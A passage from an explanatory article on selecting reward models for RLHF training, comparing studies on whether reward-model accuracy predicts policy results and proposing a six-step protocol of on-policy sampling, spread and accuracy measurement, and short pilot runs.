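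Its RewardBench 2 score was low, at 39.0 when most of the others scored above 59. But RM-Gemma-2B scored even lower, at 30.6, and was the second-best teacher for both OLMo and Llama-3.2-3B. Rejecting low scorers would have prevented two very bad results but also excluded two good teachers.

### Why the studies disagree

How well accuracy predicts training results depends heavily on which reward models are compared. Randomly flipping labels produces reward models that differ mainly in accuracy, so accuracy predicts their results fairly well. Public reward models also differ in size, training data and biases. The 13 in Shang and colleagues' study had accuracies between 78% and 86% on 500 training prompts, with a standard error of about 1.7 points each, and accuracy is unlikely to predict much over such a narrow range. Razin and colleagues found a negative correlation for accuracy because they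 included a flat reward model, and they note that the relationship can change with the reward models compared.

The choice of simulated ground truth can matter even more. Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.2-1B experiment using a Skywork reward model instead of ArmoRM as the ground truth and including ArmoRM among the 13 candidates. Rank correlations calculated from their results rise from −0.1 to 0.8 for ordinary accuracy and from 0.4 to 0.9 for harm-aware accuracy, so the limit of 0.4 doesn't hold for every ground truth.

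The higher figures may be too optimistic, though. Five of the candidates came from the same Skywork series as the new ground truth, and they took the top five places. With ArmoRM as the ground truth, the same five placed between fifth and ninth. Reward models from one series probably share some biases, which would raise both their measured accuracy and the measured gain of the policies they train. The gains also varied by about 0.1 between runs, more than the differences among most of the candidates.

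The evaluation also has to use the right prompts and account for the policy. The RewardBench 2 column in the table and the cultural study both show that accuracy is a poor predictor when it is measured on prompts unlike the ones that matter. And because internlm2-1_8b-reward was the best teacher for one policy and a very bad one for two others, no score that ignores the policy could have ranked it correctly for all three.

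Finally, the studies stop training at different points, and ranking errors do more damage in longer runs. Chen and colleagues stopped training when the KL divergence passed a threshold, while Wen and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. In the Nemotron-Cascade study, training with the smallest reward model failed only after 350 stable steps, so a shorter comparison would have missed the failure.

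### A protocol for choosing a reward model

No single measure is reliable enough to settle the choice, but a developer can use several cheap ones to narrow the field before training anything:

1. **Sample from the policy.** Take about 500 prompts from the planned training set and sample ten answers to each from the initial policy. In Shang and colleagues' setup, this is about 6% of the answers that one full training run generates, and every candidate reward model can score the same 5,000 answers.
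2. **Put the scores on one scale.** Divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 answers.
3. **Measure the spread on each prompt.** Look at the whole distribution as well as the average, which can hide many flat prompts. Read some of the answers behind the largest gaps, to see whether the gaps reflect quality, length, hedging or gibberish.
4. **Measure on-policy accuracy.** Have people or a strong independent judge rank several of the sampled answers to each prompt. Allow ties, so that the same labels also show specificity, and check separately whether the reward model recognizes the best answers.
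5. **Run short pilots.** Train the actual policy with the two to four most promising reward models, using the algorithm, normalization and KL coefficient planned for the full run. Judge the results with something unrelated to any of the candidates, and compare the policies at several points in training and at equal KL divergence.
6. **Repeat the measurements during the full run.** A reward model that separated the policy's answers well at the start may stop doing so.

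Labeling is probably the most expensive part of the first four steps. If two reward models disagree on a fifth of 500 labeled pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 2 percentage points. A developer should therefore treat candidates within a few points of each other as equal and use the pilots to choose between them.

Pilot runs also take a lot of compute. If each takes a tenth as long as a full run, testing four reward models with three random seeds each uses as much compute as 1.2 full runs. A smaller policy would use less, but the results for internlm2-1_8b-reward show that testing on a different policy can be very misleading.

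### How well the steps are tested

The strongest evidence is for evaluating reward models on the prompts planned for training. This improved predictions for all four policies in Shang and colleagues' study and for PPO in Wen and colleagues' study. Wen and colleagues' results also support ranking several answers per prompt. The evidence for measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers is mixed, but measuring reward variance requires those answers anyway.

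There is much less support for combining spread with accuracy. Razin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.940 for their combined measure, but they had only six reward models, and nobody has established that the two should be weighted equally. Since a reward model can spread its scores widely and still rank outputs in the wrong order, accuracy should probably be a minimum requirement rather than something that extra spread can offset.

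None of these studies tests whether a short pilot ranks reward models in the same order as a full run, and the order can change during training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that judging a reward model by training a policy is expensive and noisy, and that the result may depend on the algorithm, the network and the amount of compute. A pilot that uses the same algorithm and network as the full run reduces this problem but can't reveal a failure that appears only later in training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations predict policy performance better than averages do, which is a reason to check the types of prompts on which each reward model performs worst before the pilots begin.

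Researchers could test the first four steps without training more policies, because Shang and colleagues have already published training outcomes for 13 reward models and four policies, along with each reward model's accuracy on dataset pairs. Researchers would only need to sample answers from the four initial policies, score them with all 13 reward models, and label some pairs of those answers. They could then check whether choosing reward models by spread and on-policy accuracy together gives better teachers than choosing by harm-aware accuracy. They could also see whether either measurement separates OLMo, which internlm2-1_8b-reward taught well, from the two policies it ruined.
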